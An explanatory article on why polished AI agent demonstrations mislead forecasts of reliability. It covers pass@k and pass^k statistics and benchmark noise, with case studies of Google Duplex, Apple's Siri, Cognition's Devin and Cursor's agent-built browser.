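# Why polished demos mislead forecasts of AI agent reliability

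## What a demonstration shows and how repeated trials are scored

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. Companies usually introduce an agent with a live or recorded demonstration of a task they chose, and they usually don't say how many attempts came before it. Investors, customers and policymakers then use the demonstration to judge how much work agents will soon do unsupervised. That judgement depends on reliability, meaning dependable performance over repeated use, but a demonstration shows only that the agent succeeded at least once.

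A trial, or run, is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its trials at some task, and its maker runs ten trials hoping to record one success. All ten fail with probability 0.8^10, about 11%, so the maker gets at least one successful recording 89% of the time. A customer who buys the agent because of that recording can expect it to fail four times in five. The chance that it succeeds ten times in a row for the customer is about one in ten million.

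### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers have a score for each of these situations. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single trial, here 20%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds; for this agent, pass@10 is 89%. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k trials succeed.

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write programs. Sumith Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented the estimator that evaluators still use. The paper also introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code and tested on 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem had unit tests, which are short checks that the code does what it should. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Some of that gain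 came from problems the model hardly ever solves. In one of the paper's examples, a single sample passes with probability 0.005, and at that rate 100 samples still give a 39% chance of at least one working program.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure for code with good tests, because the tests pick out the working sample. Chen and colleagues point out that it amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k samples. In their experiments, a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose among 100 samples. When the researchers instead took the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% it solved with a single sample. In a filmed demonstration, whoever picks the take acts as the oracle. A customer often has nobody to choose among attempts, and a second attempt doesn't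 reverse a refund that the first one sent to the wrong person.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs that need "reliability and consistency", and associates pass@k with discovering solutions. The benchmark has an agent talk with simulated customers of a shop or an airline, then compares the company's database with the one correct outcome. The leading agents of the day did badly on pass^k.

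### Estimating the scores from a limited number of trials

Nobody knows an agent's true success rate at a task. An evaluator runs n trials, counts c successes and estimates from those. The usual formulas, which the evaluator applies to each task before averaging over tasks, are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas cover every set of k trials among the n that the evaluator ran. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and k is 3. Of the 120 possible sets of three trials, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Only two trials failed, so every set of three contains at least one success and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

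The shortcut of raising the observed success rate c/n to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains. It in effect draws the same run more than once and counts a repeated success as a new one. Because raising to a power is a convex operation, lucky counts push the result up by more than unlucky counts pull it down. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the real pass^8 is 16.8%, but evaluators who ran ten trials each and used the shortcut would report 28.7% on average.

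The proper formula is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off when k is close to n. Eight successes in ten trials give a pass^8 of 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failures. The shortcut gives 16.8%. With the proper formula, nine successes would give 20%, ten would give 100%, and fewer than eight would give zero. For an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time, the variance formula in Milletarì and Kundu gives a standard error of about 30 percentage points. The shortcut's standard error is only slightly lower, at 29 points. Evaluators need more trials per task, a smaller k, or many tasks over which the errors partly cancel. With 100 such tasks, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

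### What an average success rate hides

Two agents can have the same pass@1 of 90% even if one succeeds 90% of the time at every task, while the other always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

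These two agents are the extremes. Any agent with a pass@1 of 90% has a pass^8 somewhere between 43% and 90%, and a buyer can't tell where from pass@1 alone. A buyer of the second agent can find out which tasks it fails at and give those to a person. With the first agent, someone has to check every task, because each carries the same risk of failure.

Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. They combined each model with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps, and repeated every configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. One of the agents had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If all 500 problems had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The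 measured scores were 52.9% and 15.5%, so difficulty was very uneven. The agent solved some problems nearly every time and nearly always failed a larger group. The difference between the two scores means that on about 37% of the problems, five attempts will include both a success and a failure. A recording of one attempt is least informative on those problems.

Newer and stronger models still show this. *E-Bench* (July 2026) tested agents that operate product software through tools. The best model, Kimi-K3, had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%, while GPT-5.5 had 83.0% and 57.6%. Both models therefore had mixed results across three tries on at least a quarter of the tasks. Models can also rank differently by average score than by pass^3. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on general service tasks and professional dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest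 average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%. *Claw-Eval* also injected transient faults of the kind real services produce, such as timeouts, and pass@3 stayed roughly the same while pass^3 dropped by up to 24 points. Such faults would therefore have little effect on a company's chance of recording at least one success in three tries, even though they make its agent less reliable.

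### Noise in published benchmark scores

Companies often publish benchmark scores alongside a demo video. A benchmark covers hundreds of tasks that the company didn't pick one by one, but most papers on agents run each task only once and call the result pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations, running each ten times under identical conditions, and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. When a laboratory announces a gain of two or three points from single runs, the difference may be due to chance.

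Setting a model's temperature to zero does not remove the noise. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero a model should in theory produce the same text every time. In practice, rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause differences, and scores at temperature zero varied about as much as before. Runs typically diverge within the first 1% of an attempt. In one example, two runs on a problem in the web framework Django had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then planned to search for a particular component, so its first command searched a single file. In the second, it planned to look through the source code, so its first command searched a whole directory. The first run ended with a patch in the wrong place, and the second solved the problem.

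Noise between runs is a reason to ignore narrow leads on a leaderboard, but a poor reason to dismiss large jumps. At the median level of noise in the study, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a true difference of two points (with 80% power, at the 5% significance level) and 36 runs to detect a difference of one point. A ten-point difference can show up in a single run. Ye and colleagues found that variation between trials in their benchmark was much smaller than the gaps between models.

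### How many clean runs support a claim

Suppose a company reports n runs in a row with no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a streak is (1 − p)^n. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would produce a streak that long less than 5% of the time. More generally, after n clean runs, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs.

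A short streak of successes is weak evidence of reliability. Ten clean runs are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. A single clean run, even one that nobody selected, excludes only failure rates above 95%. Every run also has to be counted. If one run fails, the number needed for the 1% claim rises from 299 to 473, so a company that quietly drops a failure it considers a fluke makes its evidence look much stronger than it is. Milletarì and Kundu warn that when every run succeeds, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, which wrongly suggests certainty.

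The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the buyer has in mind. A buyer who sees 300 clean repetitions of one booking learns a lot about that booking but hardly anything about the next one. Milletarì and Kundu show this with a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times. An analyst who treats the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gets a standard error of 2.5 points for performance on tasks of that kind. The correct figure is 7.3 points, because the benchmark has only 20 tasks, however many times each is attempted.

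### From one performance to general competence

People who watch an agent do one thing well also tend to conclude that it can do other things well, and more trials of the filmed task would not solve this problem. They constantly reason this way about each other, with some success. In the laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), subjects predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than an AI's. Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always add, so one impressive performance is decent evidence that a person can do easier tasks.

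Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make the same assumption about machines. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to human test-takers. ChatGPT did better overall (82% against 67%), but its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants who predicted its results, with money at stake, expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Human difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected predictions about another person. After seeing ChatGPT succeed, participants raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for humans. A demonstration of a difficult task raises expectations in the same way, whether or not its maker intends it to.

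The same researchers then studied how people act on such beliefs. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI on easy and hard problems. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After this practice, 34% of participants still chose the AI for every problem when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral black box. The groups were small, with just under 60 people in each, but the result fits the idea that presenting an AI as humanlike encourages people to reason about it as they would about a human.

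The abilities of AI models and agents are uneven, even across very similar tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a model answers one prompt correctly and then makes a confident error on another that looks almost the same. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few exam questions can establish that a person understands a concept only because people misunderstand it in a limited number of familiar ways. A model that misunderstands it in other ways can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept. A demonstration is even weaker evidence than such an exam, because it shows a single task chosen by the agent's developer.

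Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* to study how people generalize from a language model's answers. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people changed nothing, which is evidence against the idea that any success raises confidence in a model's other answers. When people did generalize, they could be badly wrong. Respondents who saw a model correctly track which player held which position in a soccer puzzle became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong. Wrong answers also changed people's estimates more often than right ones did, so an audience that sees only successes misses the evidence most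 likely to change its expectations.

The study also reports that larger models can induce false confidence. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence. The second result calls for some caution because the eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers generated the users' beliefs with a statistical model of their respondents. The reasoning behind it is stronger. Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second system is at least as good as the first at everything. But if its users conclude from the calculus that it can do all mathematics, they will give it work it gets wrong, and it will end up with the worse record.

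Later experiments support parts of this account. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points of extra confidence participants had at the end of one task, they began the next, unrelated task with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Slow revision limits how much a single film can mislead, but it also means that a false impression takes many failures to wear off. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had earlier found that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

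In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures among them, and then let them bid to use the tool on tasks worth 50 cents each. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was about one cent and not statistically significant. The number of failures did matter, as average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. That drop still looks small, because the tool's expected value would have fallen from 45 cents to 25 if the observed failure rates had carried over. These participants had seen all ten attempts, including the failures, followed by a summary with the percentage of errors.

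## Voice assistants: Google Duplex and Apple's Siri

Applying the scores for repeated trials to a demo assumes that the agent achieved the filmed success on its own and that it existed when its maker announced it. Two well-known voice assistant launches cast doubt on both assumptions. Google played recordings of its telephone agent, Duplex, in 2018, and a year later people were still involved in more than a third of its calls. Apple presented a new version of Siri with a video mock-up in 2024, and the public got the features 27 months later.

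### The Duplex recordings

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced Duplex at the company's developer conference in May 2018. TOP500's *Did Google AI Just Pass the Turing Test?* (2018) describes the five-minute demonstration, in which Duplex made an appointment at a hair salon and called a restaurant. Both calls were recordings. The salon call played line by line on a 60-foot screen, with pauses and "ummms", and according to Android Central's *What is Google Duplex?* the person who answered didn't seem to know that the caller was a computer. Pichai told the audience that Google was still developing the technology, and the NZ Herald noted at the time that the company had yet to show it live.

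Two Google engineers, Leviathan and Matias (2018), published a longer account, *Google Duplex*, the same day. It describes the example calls as "conversations between a fully automatic computer system and real businesses". According to the account, Duplex could talk only about narrow subjects in which Google had trained it deeply, such as booking certain kinds of appointment. It completed "the majority of its tasks" alone and passed a task to a human operator when it recognized that it couldn't complete it. In a new subject, operators also monitored its calls and could correct its behavior as it spoke, until the calls were good enough for them to stop.

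"The majority" can mean anything above half. Leviathan and Matias gave no exact rate, and they didn't say how many recordings Google chose these from.

Much of their post explains how Google made the voice sound natural. The engineers added "hmm" and "uh", and Duplex could answer simple remarks like "hello?" in under a tenth of a second by skipping its main neural network. These features made the recordings more impressive, but a caller can sound perfectly human and still fail to get a table. Given what Dreyfuss and Raux found about people who use an AI with a name and a humanlike manner, the features probably also made the recordings more misleading.

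### Duplex a year later

By May 2019 Duplex was available in every US state except Kentucky and Louisiana, according to Android Police's *25 percent of Google Duplex calls are actually conducted by humans* (2019). That month Google told The New York Times that a person began about 25% of calls, and that people stepped in on about 15% of the calls the machine began (*Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, 2019). So about 64% of calls (75% × 85%) ran without human help. Counting the calls that people began, the intervention rate, meaning the share of tasks in which a person had to step in, was about 36%.

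Some of those calls may not have needed a person. Google said that it used human callers when it was unsure whether a business took reservations, for instance, or when it thought the user might be a spammer. Duplex could have handled 89% of all calls alone if it could have completed every call that people began, and 64% if it would have failed at all of them. Even at 89%, one call in nine needed help, in a task that Google had picked because it was narrow.

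The reporters asked Duplex for a table more than a dozen times and got four reservations. Several restaurants turned them down because they took bookings only for parties of ten or more, which better conversation would not have changed. People made three of the four bookings. When the waiter asked one of these callers, a man with an Irish accent, if he was a robot, he laughed and said no. Google later confirmed that he worked in a call center. Duplex made the fourth booking by itself. The restaurant's manager kept asking for the date and party size, then asked whether there would be children. Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. The ability Google demonstrated on stage was real, but Duplex did less of the work than the recordings implied.

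Three human callers in four bookings looks much worse than Google's 25%, but the sample is tiny. If people began a quarter of calls at random, a set of four would include three or more human callers about 5% of the time. The choice wasn't random either, because two of the bookings were at the same restaurant. A Google product manager said the company might have lacked signals that this restaurant took reservations. (It still used a human caller there the next day, after the first booking had gone through.)

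Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's assistant, defended the use of human operators. He said the company wasn't aggressively trying to remove them, since that could make the calls worse for business owners, and that it wanted the need for them to fall gradually. The New York Times objected that the 2018 presentation hadn't mentioned human intervention. Google's engineers had mentioned the operators in their post, and the AI lecturer Jerry Kaplan compared the arrangement to a television advertisement whose footnotes contradict its message. The engineers did not disclose in the post how often operators stepped in.

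The share of calls involving people fell quickly after that. In October 2020, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported more than a million completed bookings and said 99% of calls were fully automated. By then Duplex was also calling businesses to ask about opening hours and takeout, which is probably easier than negotiating an appointment. These calls had produced over 3 million updates to Google's listings. If bookings made up a quarter of all calls, at least 96% of them must have been fully automated for the overall figure to reach 99%. If they made up a tenth, the automated share of bookings could have been as low as 90%. Both are far above the 64% of May 2019. However, a fully automated call can still end without a booking, and Google didn't report what share ended with one.

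By then, Google had put the technology to other uses, such as waiting on hold for phone users and filling in web pages to rent a car or buy movie tickets.

### What Apple showed in 2024

Apple announced its new Siri at its developer conference on June 10, 2024, as part of the AI features it called Apple Intelligence. Siri would use the personal data on a user's phone to answer questions, take actions inside apps, and understand what was on the screen. Tsai (2026) recounts in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* that Apple then advertised these abilities when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. The campaign included television commercials and a film with an actress, which Apple later withdrew, according to heise online's *Siri meeting at Apple*. Apple had scheduled the features for spring 2025.

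In March 2025 Apple postponed the Siri features indefinitely. Robby Walker, the senior director who oversaw Siri, then told his staff that the delays were "ugly", especially because Apple had shown the features in public before they were finished, according to people familiar with his remarks who spoke to Bloomberg. The fullest version of that report is The Star's *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). Bloomberg also reported that the 2024 presentation had used a video mock-up when Apple had only a barely working prototype. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment on the meeting.

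Walker told the staff that the delay was due to quality. In Bloomberg's paraphrase, the features worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time", which implies a failure rate between one in five and one in three. People often quote only the one in three, and an earlier version of the report, The Edge Malaysia's *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), added that interpretation itself. The figure is also secondhand, with no account of which requests Apple tested or how often.

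Even so, it's a rare glimpse of a company's internal success rate for something it was advertising. If the rate was the same for every request, a user who made three requests in a row would have a 30% chance of getting what they wanted all three times at the low end of the range, and a 51% chance at the high end. Walker said he wanted "something they can really count on", and added that competitors might have released the features in this state or worse.

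At the same meeting he showed the features working. Siri found his driver's license number, pulled up specific photos of a child, and put content into an email and added recipients. The staff saw these successes along with the success rate, whereas Apple's customers had seen only successes, in a video Apple made when the software barely worked.

### The advertising review and the lawsuit

The National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, was the first outside body to examine Apple's claims. Compliance with its decisions is voluntary. Apple's website had put the words "Available Now" above descriptions of features that it released in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. In *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (BBB National Programs, April 2025), the division found that Apple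 couldn't support the claim when it first made it, and that footnotes were not enough to correct it.

The new Siri abilities had also appeared under the same heading. During the inquiry, Apple told the division that they would be delayed, changed its materials and permanently withdrew a video demonstration called "More Personal Siri", so the division never ruled on the Siri claims. Apple did not mention the video in its reply, but said it disagreed with the findings about features "that are available to users now" and would follow the recommendations.

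Buyers had already sued Apple in March 2025. In *Landsheft v. Apple*, they argued that they had paid extra for features that Apple marketed as ready. The plaintiffs estimated the extra at 5.5% of the price from a survey, according to *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. On an average price of about $1,110, that is $61 a phone, or $2.26 billion across some 37 million devices. This is one side's estimate, but it gives an idea of how much a convincing demonstration may be worth to the company that makes it.

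Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million, about 11% of that sum, and admitted no wrongdoing. It had argued that it told buyers from the start that features would arrive over time, that some advertised features had shipped, that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri, and that any damages disappear once the missing features arrive. No court ruled on these arguments. Owners can file claims until December 21, 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). The latest estimate, in GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026), is at least $61 per device, with payment in 2027. Divided among 37 million devices, $250 million is less than $7 each, so the estimate implies that most owners won't claim.

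### The Siri that shipped

The features were delayed again in February 2026, by which time Apple planned to run them on Google's Gemini models. In June, Apple presented a rebuilt assistant, now called Siri AI, and let developers try a test version. The assistant reached the public in the week of September 17 with iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's operating system.

Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, used the test version to repeat the demonstrations from Apple's 2026 presentation with questions about his own life, and nearly all of them worked. This was a useful check because Apple had chosen the tasks but not the data. Siri did less well on some requests that Apple hadn't shown. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?* found in a July test that Siri couldn't search the reviewer's call history or older reminders.

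The technology writer David Pogue ran the largest test of the finished product, trying 125 different requests. At the success rate Walker reported in 2025, 25 to 42 of them would have failed. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) describes the result as "some surprising successes and a few failures", with the failures pointing to apps, such as Health, that Siri can't yet reach properly. That looks like a large improvement, but the comparison is loose. Pogue wrote his own requests after using the test version all summer, so he had a good idea of what Siri could do, and 125 different requests test Siri's range more than its consistency.

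*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), a log of one day's use, gives a better sense of the problems that remain. Siri found Pogue's hotel membership number while he stood at the front desk, and identified a barbecue restaurant from an earlier trip using his photos. It couldn't find his picture with Apple's Tim Cook, but did find it when he asked for photos taken at Apple's headquarters. When he asked for the closest food of any kind, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building, an answer that a benchmark checking only distance would have counted as correct.

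Other users were also positive about Siri. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called it really capable but complained that it takes several seconds to pause audio. Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, had expected Google's assistant to win but preferred Siri because of its links to other companies' apps. Those links are close to what Apple advertised in 2024.

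### Staged, unfinished or unreliable

Duplex and Siri went wrong in different ways, not all of them fakery, so a forecaster needs a different correction for each.

When human help is hidden, the audience credits a machine with work that people do. This happened with Duplex in 2019, at least for anyone who had seen only the stage presentation, and with Presto's drive-through ordering system, which used human order-takers. The problem is hard to notice from outside because the service works for the customer. But its cost and capacity still depend on how many people the company employs, so a forecaster needs to know how often people intervene, which can't be inferred from the success rate.

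If Bloomberg's report is right, Siri was unfinished in June 2024 and couldn't yet do what Apple's film showed. Success rates are of little use for such a product because there is hardly anything to test. A live trial by an outsider would have exposed the problem in minutes, so a maker's refusal to allow one is evidence that the product is unfinished. It isn't proof, because Google announced Duplex with only recordings and Duplex turned out to work.

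By March 2025 Siri was in a third condition, in which the features existed but failed too often. A short live trial can easily miss this fault, as Walker's demonstration to his staff shows. Only repeated trials on requests that the maker didn't choose will measure it. This is the most encouraging of the three conditions for a forecaster who expects the ability to arrive, because the remaining work is to raise a known success rate. That work can still take a long time, as it did for Siri, which needed another 18 months and a rebuilt system.

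### How far off the dates would have been

Suppose a forecaster had treated each announcement as the date on which the ability arrived.

| Ability | Announced | Arrived | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplex available in most US states | May 2018 | by May 2019 | up to 12 months |
| Duplex calls almost always free of human help | May 2018 | between May 2019 and October 2020 | 12 to 29 months |
| Siri using personal data and acting inside apps | June 2024 | September 2026 | 27 months |

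Relying on Apple's own schedule for Siri would have helped, but its target of spring 2025 was still about 17 months too early. The date of Google's Duplex announcement was right only for the narrowest question, whether a computer could complete one such phone call by itself, and only if one accepts Google's word about its recordings.

Forecasters could also be too skeptical. In 2019, The New York Times reported that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans". A reader who concluded that automated calling was mostly a trick would have been wrong within 17 months. Both demonstrations pointed to abilities that did arrive. A lag of over two years is not a general rule, because these two launches are famous partly for what went wrong.

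The size of the error also depends on whether the forecast is about one company or AI in general. RedShark News reported in June 2026 that one tester judged the new Siri to be about where ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had been six months earlier. If that's right, someone who took Apple's video as a sign of what AI assistants in general could do was about 18 months early, and someone who took it as a description of the iPhone was 27 months early.

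## Coding agents on show: Devin, a web browser and a C compiler

A phone call or a video mock-up gives outsiders little to inspect, but programmers can check a coding agent's work line by line if the maker publishes the code or films it closely enough. They did this for three well-known showcases: the startup Cognition's agent Devin, announced in March 2024, and a web browser built by Cursor's agents and a C compiler built by Anthropic's, both in early 2026.

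### Devin's launch video and benchmark score

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented seven examples of Devin's work. The last was a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer vision model for spotting road damage, sampled the results and compiled a report. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, wrote that the company had tried giving Devin real Upwork jobs "and it could do those too".

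Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job in *Debunking Devin* (2024). The client had asked for detailed instructions for running the model on a server rented from Amazon. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* (2024), Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which didn't mention instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. Brown also found that the error Devin fixes in the video was in a file Devin itself had written, not in the client's code.

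Most of Devin's work was also unnecessary. The model came with instructions for running it, which worked once Brown changed one line. He finished the job in about half an hour, while the timestamps in the video show Devin working for many hours and into the next day. According to the video's description, viewers would watch Devin get paid, but the video shows no payment.

Brown uses AI to write code and didn't argue that Devin was useless. Devin succeeded in getting an old model running, although nobody had asked for that.

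The launch post also gave a benchmark score, which got much less attention than the video. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves one if its change to the code passes the project's tests. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes running Devin on a random quarter of them, 570 problems, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Devin solved 79, or 13.86%. The best earlier system had solved 1.96% when it had to find the right files itself, and 4.80% when researchers told it which files to edit. Cognition published Devin's changes so that others could check them, and described some of the failures, including one where Devin had to add the same option to every dataset in a library and missed two.

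With 570 problems, the margin of error from sampling is about 3 percentage points either way, so the score gave a good idea of how often Devin succeeded on tasks of that kind: about one time in seven. Cognition didn't say how many attempts it made to collect the seven examples in its launch post, but it would have needed about 50 if they were as hard for Devin as an average SWE-bench problem.

### Outsiders try Devin

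Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024 for $500 a month. Husain, Flath and Whitaker of the research lab Answer.AI then gave it 20 tasks from their own work. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive (*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, 2025).

Devin succeeded at its first two tasks. It copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, and it built a planet tracker for a user who gave all the instructions from his phone. If the team had stopped there, it could have reported a perfect record. Devin succeeded at only one of the next 18 tasks, which was to research how to build a chat bot, and the code in that research was partly wrong. It did not succeed at any of the nine tasks that involved analyzing or changing existing code, which is most of what software engineers do.

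The failures took up a lot of time. Devin spent over a day trying to put several applications into one deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. Tasks similar to the early successes failed, and the team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Without such a pattern, a buyer has to check everything the agent does.

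An engineer at the company Liquid AI had a similar experience, described in *Testing Devin* (2024). The engineer gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application, at a total cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and partly succeeded at another.

Devin succeeded at 15% of Answer.AI's tasks and 10% of Liquid AI's, close to the 13.86% of problems it solved in SWE-bench. Some of this agreement is luck, because the tasks were different, Cognition had changed Devin in the meantime, and Answer.AI's 3 successes in 20 tasks are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 38%. Still, a customer who ignored the video and relied on the benchmark score would have had about the right expectations.

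At $500 a month, an agent can be useful long before it can work unsupervised. Devin had a low success rate, but after four months the engineer at Liquid AI thought it was a good investment at that price and had also subscribed for personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. The engineer still had to finish its work, and reported that it failed when tasks became even slightly more complex.

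### Devin's later record

Cognition grew quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $492 million and a valuation of $26 billion by May 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元*, 2026). Part of that revenue came from Windsurf, a code editor that Cognition bought in 2025 and in which the programmer stays in control. Huxiu also reports that Cognition now presents Devin as a tool for the tedious jobs that programmers put off, instead of as a replacement for programmers. Anthropic, whose models Cognition uses, lists Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among its customers. Sales figures show that customers find the products worth paying for, but they don't measure how often the products succeed.

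Devin's most striking success came in September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored RSA-260 by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. RSA-260 is a 260-digit (862-bit) number from a series published as a challenge to test the security of RSA encryption. It was the largest RSA number factored so far, as Cook notes in *New RSA number factored*. The previous record was 829 bits. An early report in Scientific American said that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting accounts. Lu's own account, *Factoring RSA-260* (2026), explains that he developed and ran the program with Devin. The calculation ran on spare computers, but he estimated that it would have cost about $400,000 at market prices.

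Anyone can check the answer with one division, and nobody needs Devin to factor the same number twice, so this demo doesn't raise the questions that the Upwork video did. Cognition also didn't invent the task. But Lu is an expert who directed the work, and Devin started from existing factoring software, which it adapted to run on graphics chips. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Devin would handle an unclear request from someone who can't judge its code. The ability also wasn't unique to Devin, since an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor an 896-bit number 16 days later, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

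The launch video was poor evidence of what Devin could do in March 2024, but a much better guide to the next two years. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that its new model solved 80.9% of SWE-Bench-Verified, a subset of the same benchmark. Models may have seen some of the solutions in training, as Cognition had already acknowledged in 2024, but that can't explain all of such a large improvement. Someone who watched Brown's video and concluded that AI software engineers were a fantasy would have made a worse forecast than someone who believed Cognition's slogan but expected it to come true two years later.

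The benchmark score was more useful than either video. It gave a realistic success rate for March 2024, and the sevenfold increase over the best earlier unaided system showed how fast agents were improving.

### Cursor's web browser

By 2026 companies were showing much larger projects. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents, described one in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026). Hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Cursor didn't give the cost in dollars, but it said its experiments with long-running agents had used trillions of tokens.

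People had set up the agents' work in advance. In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. They avoided hard problems and held on to tasks for too long, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the plans, while a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The developers also gave the agents copies of the official web standards to work from.

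Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of" worked but was very far from matching the engines behind Chrome and Safari. He also said its rendering engine, which turns a page's code into an image, was built from scratch.

Programmers who downloaded the code couldn't get it to run at first. The developer embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the build stopped with 34 errors. The developer also checked the last 100 changes and found none that built cleanly. Others pointed out that the browser used existing open-source libraries for jobs such as reading HTML and CSS, so "from scratch" was an exaggeration.

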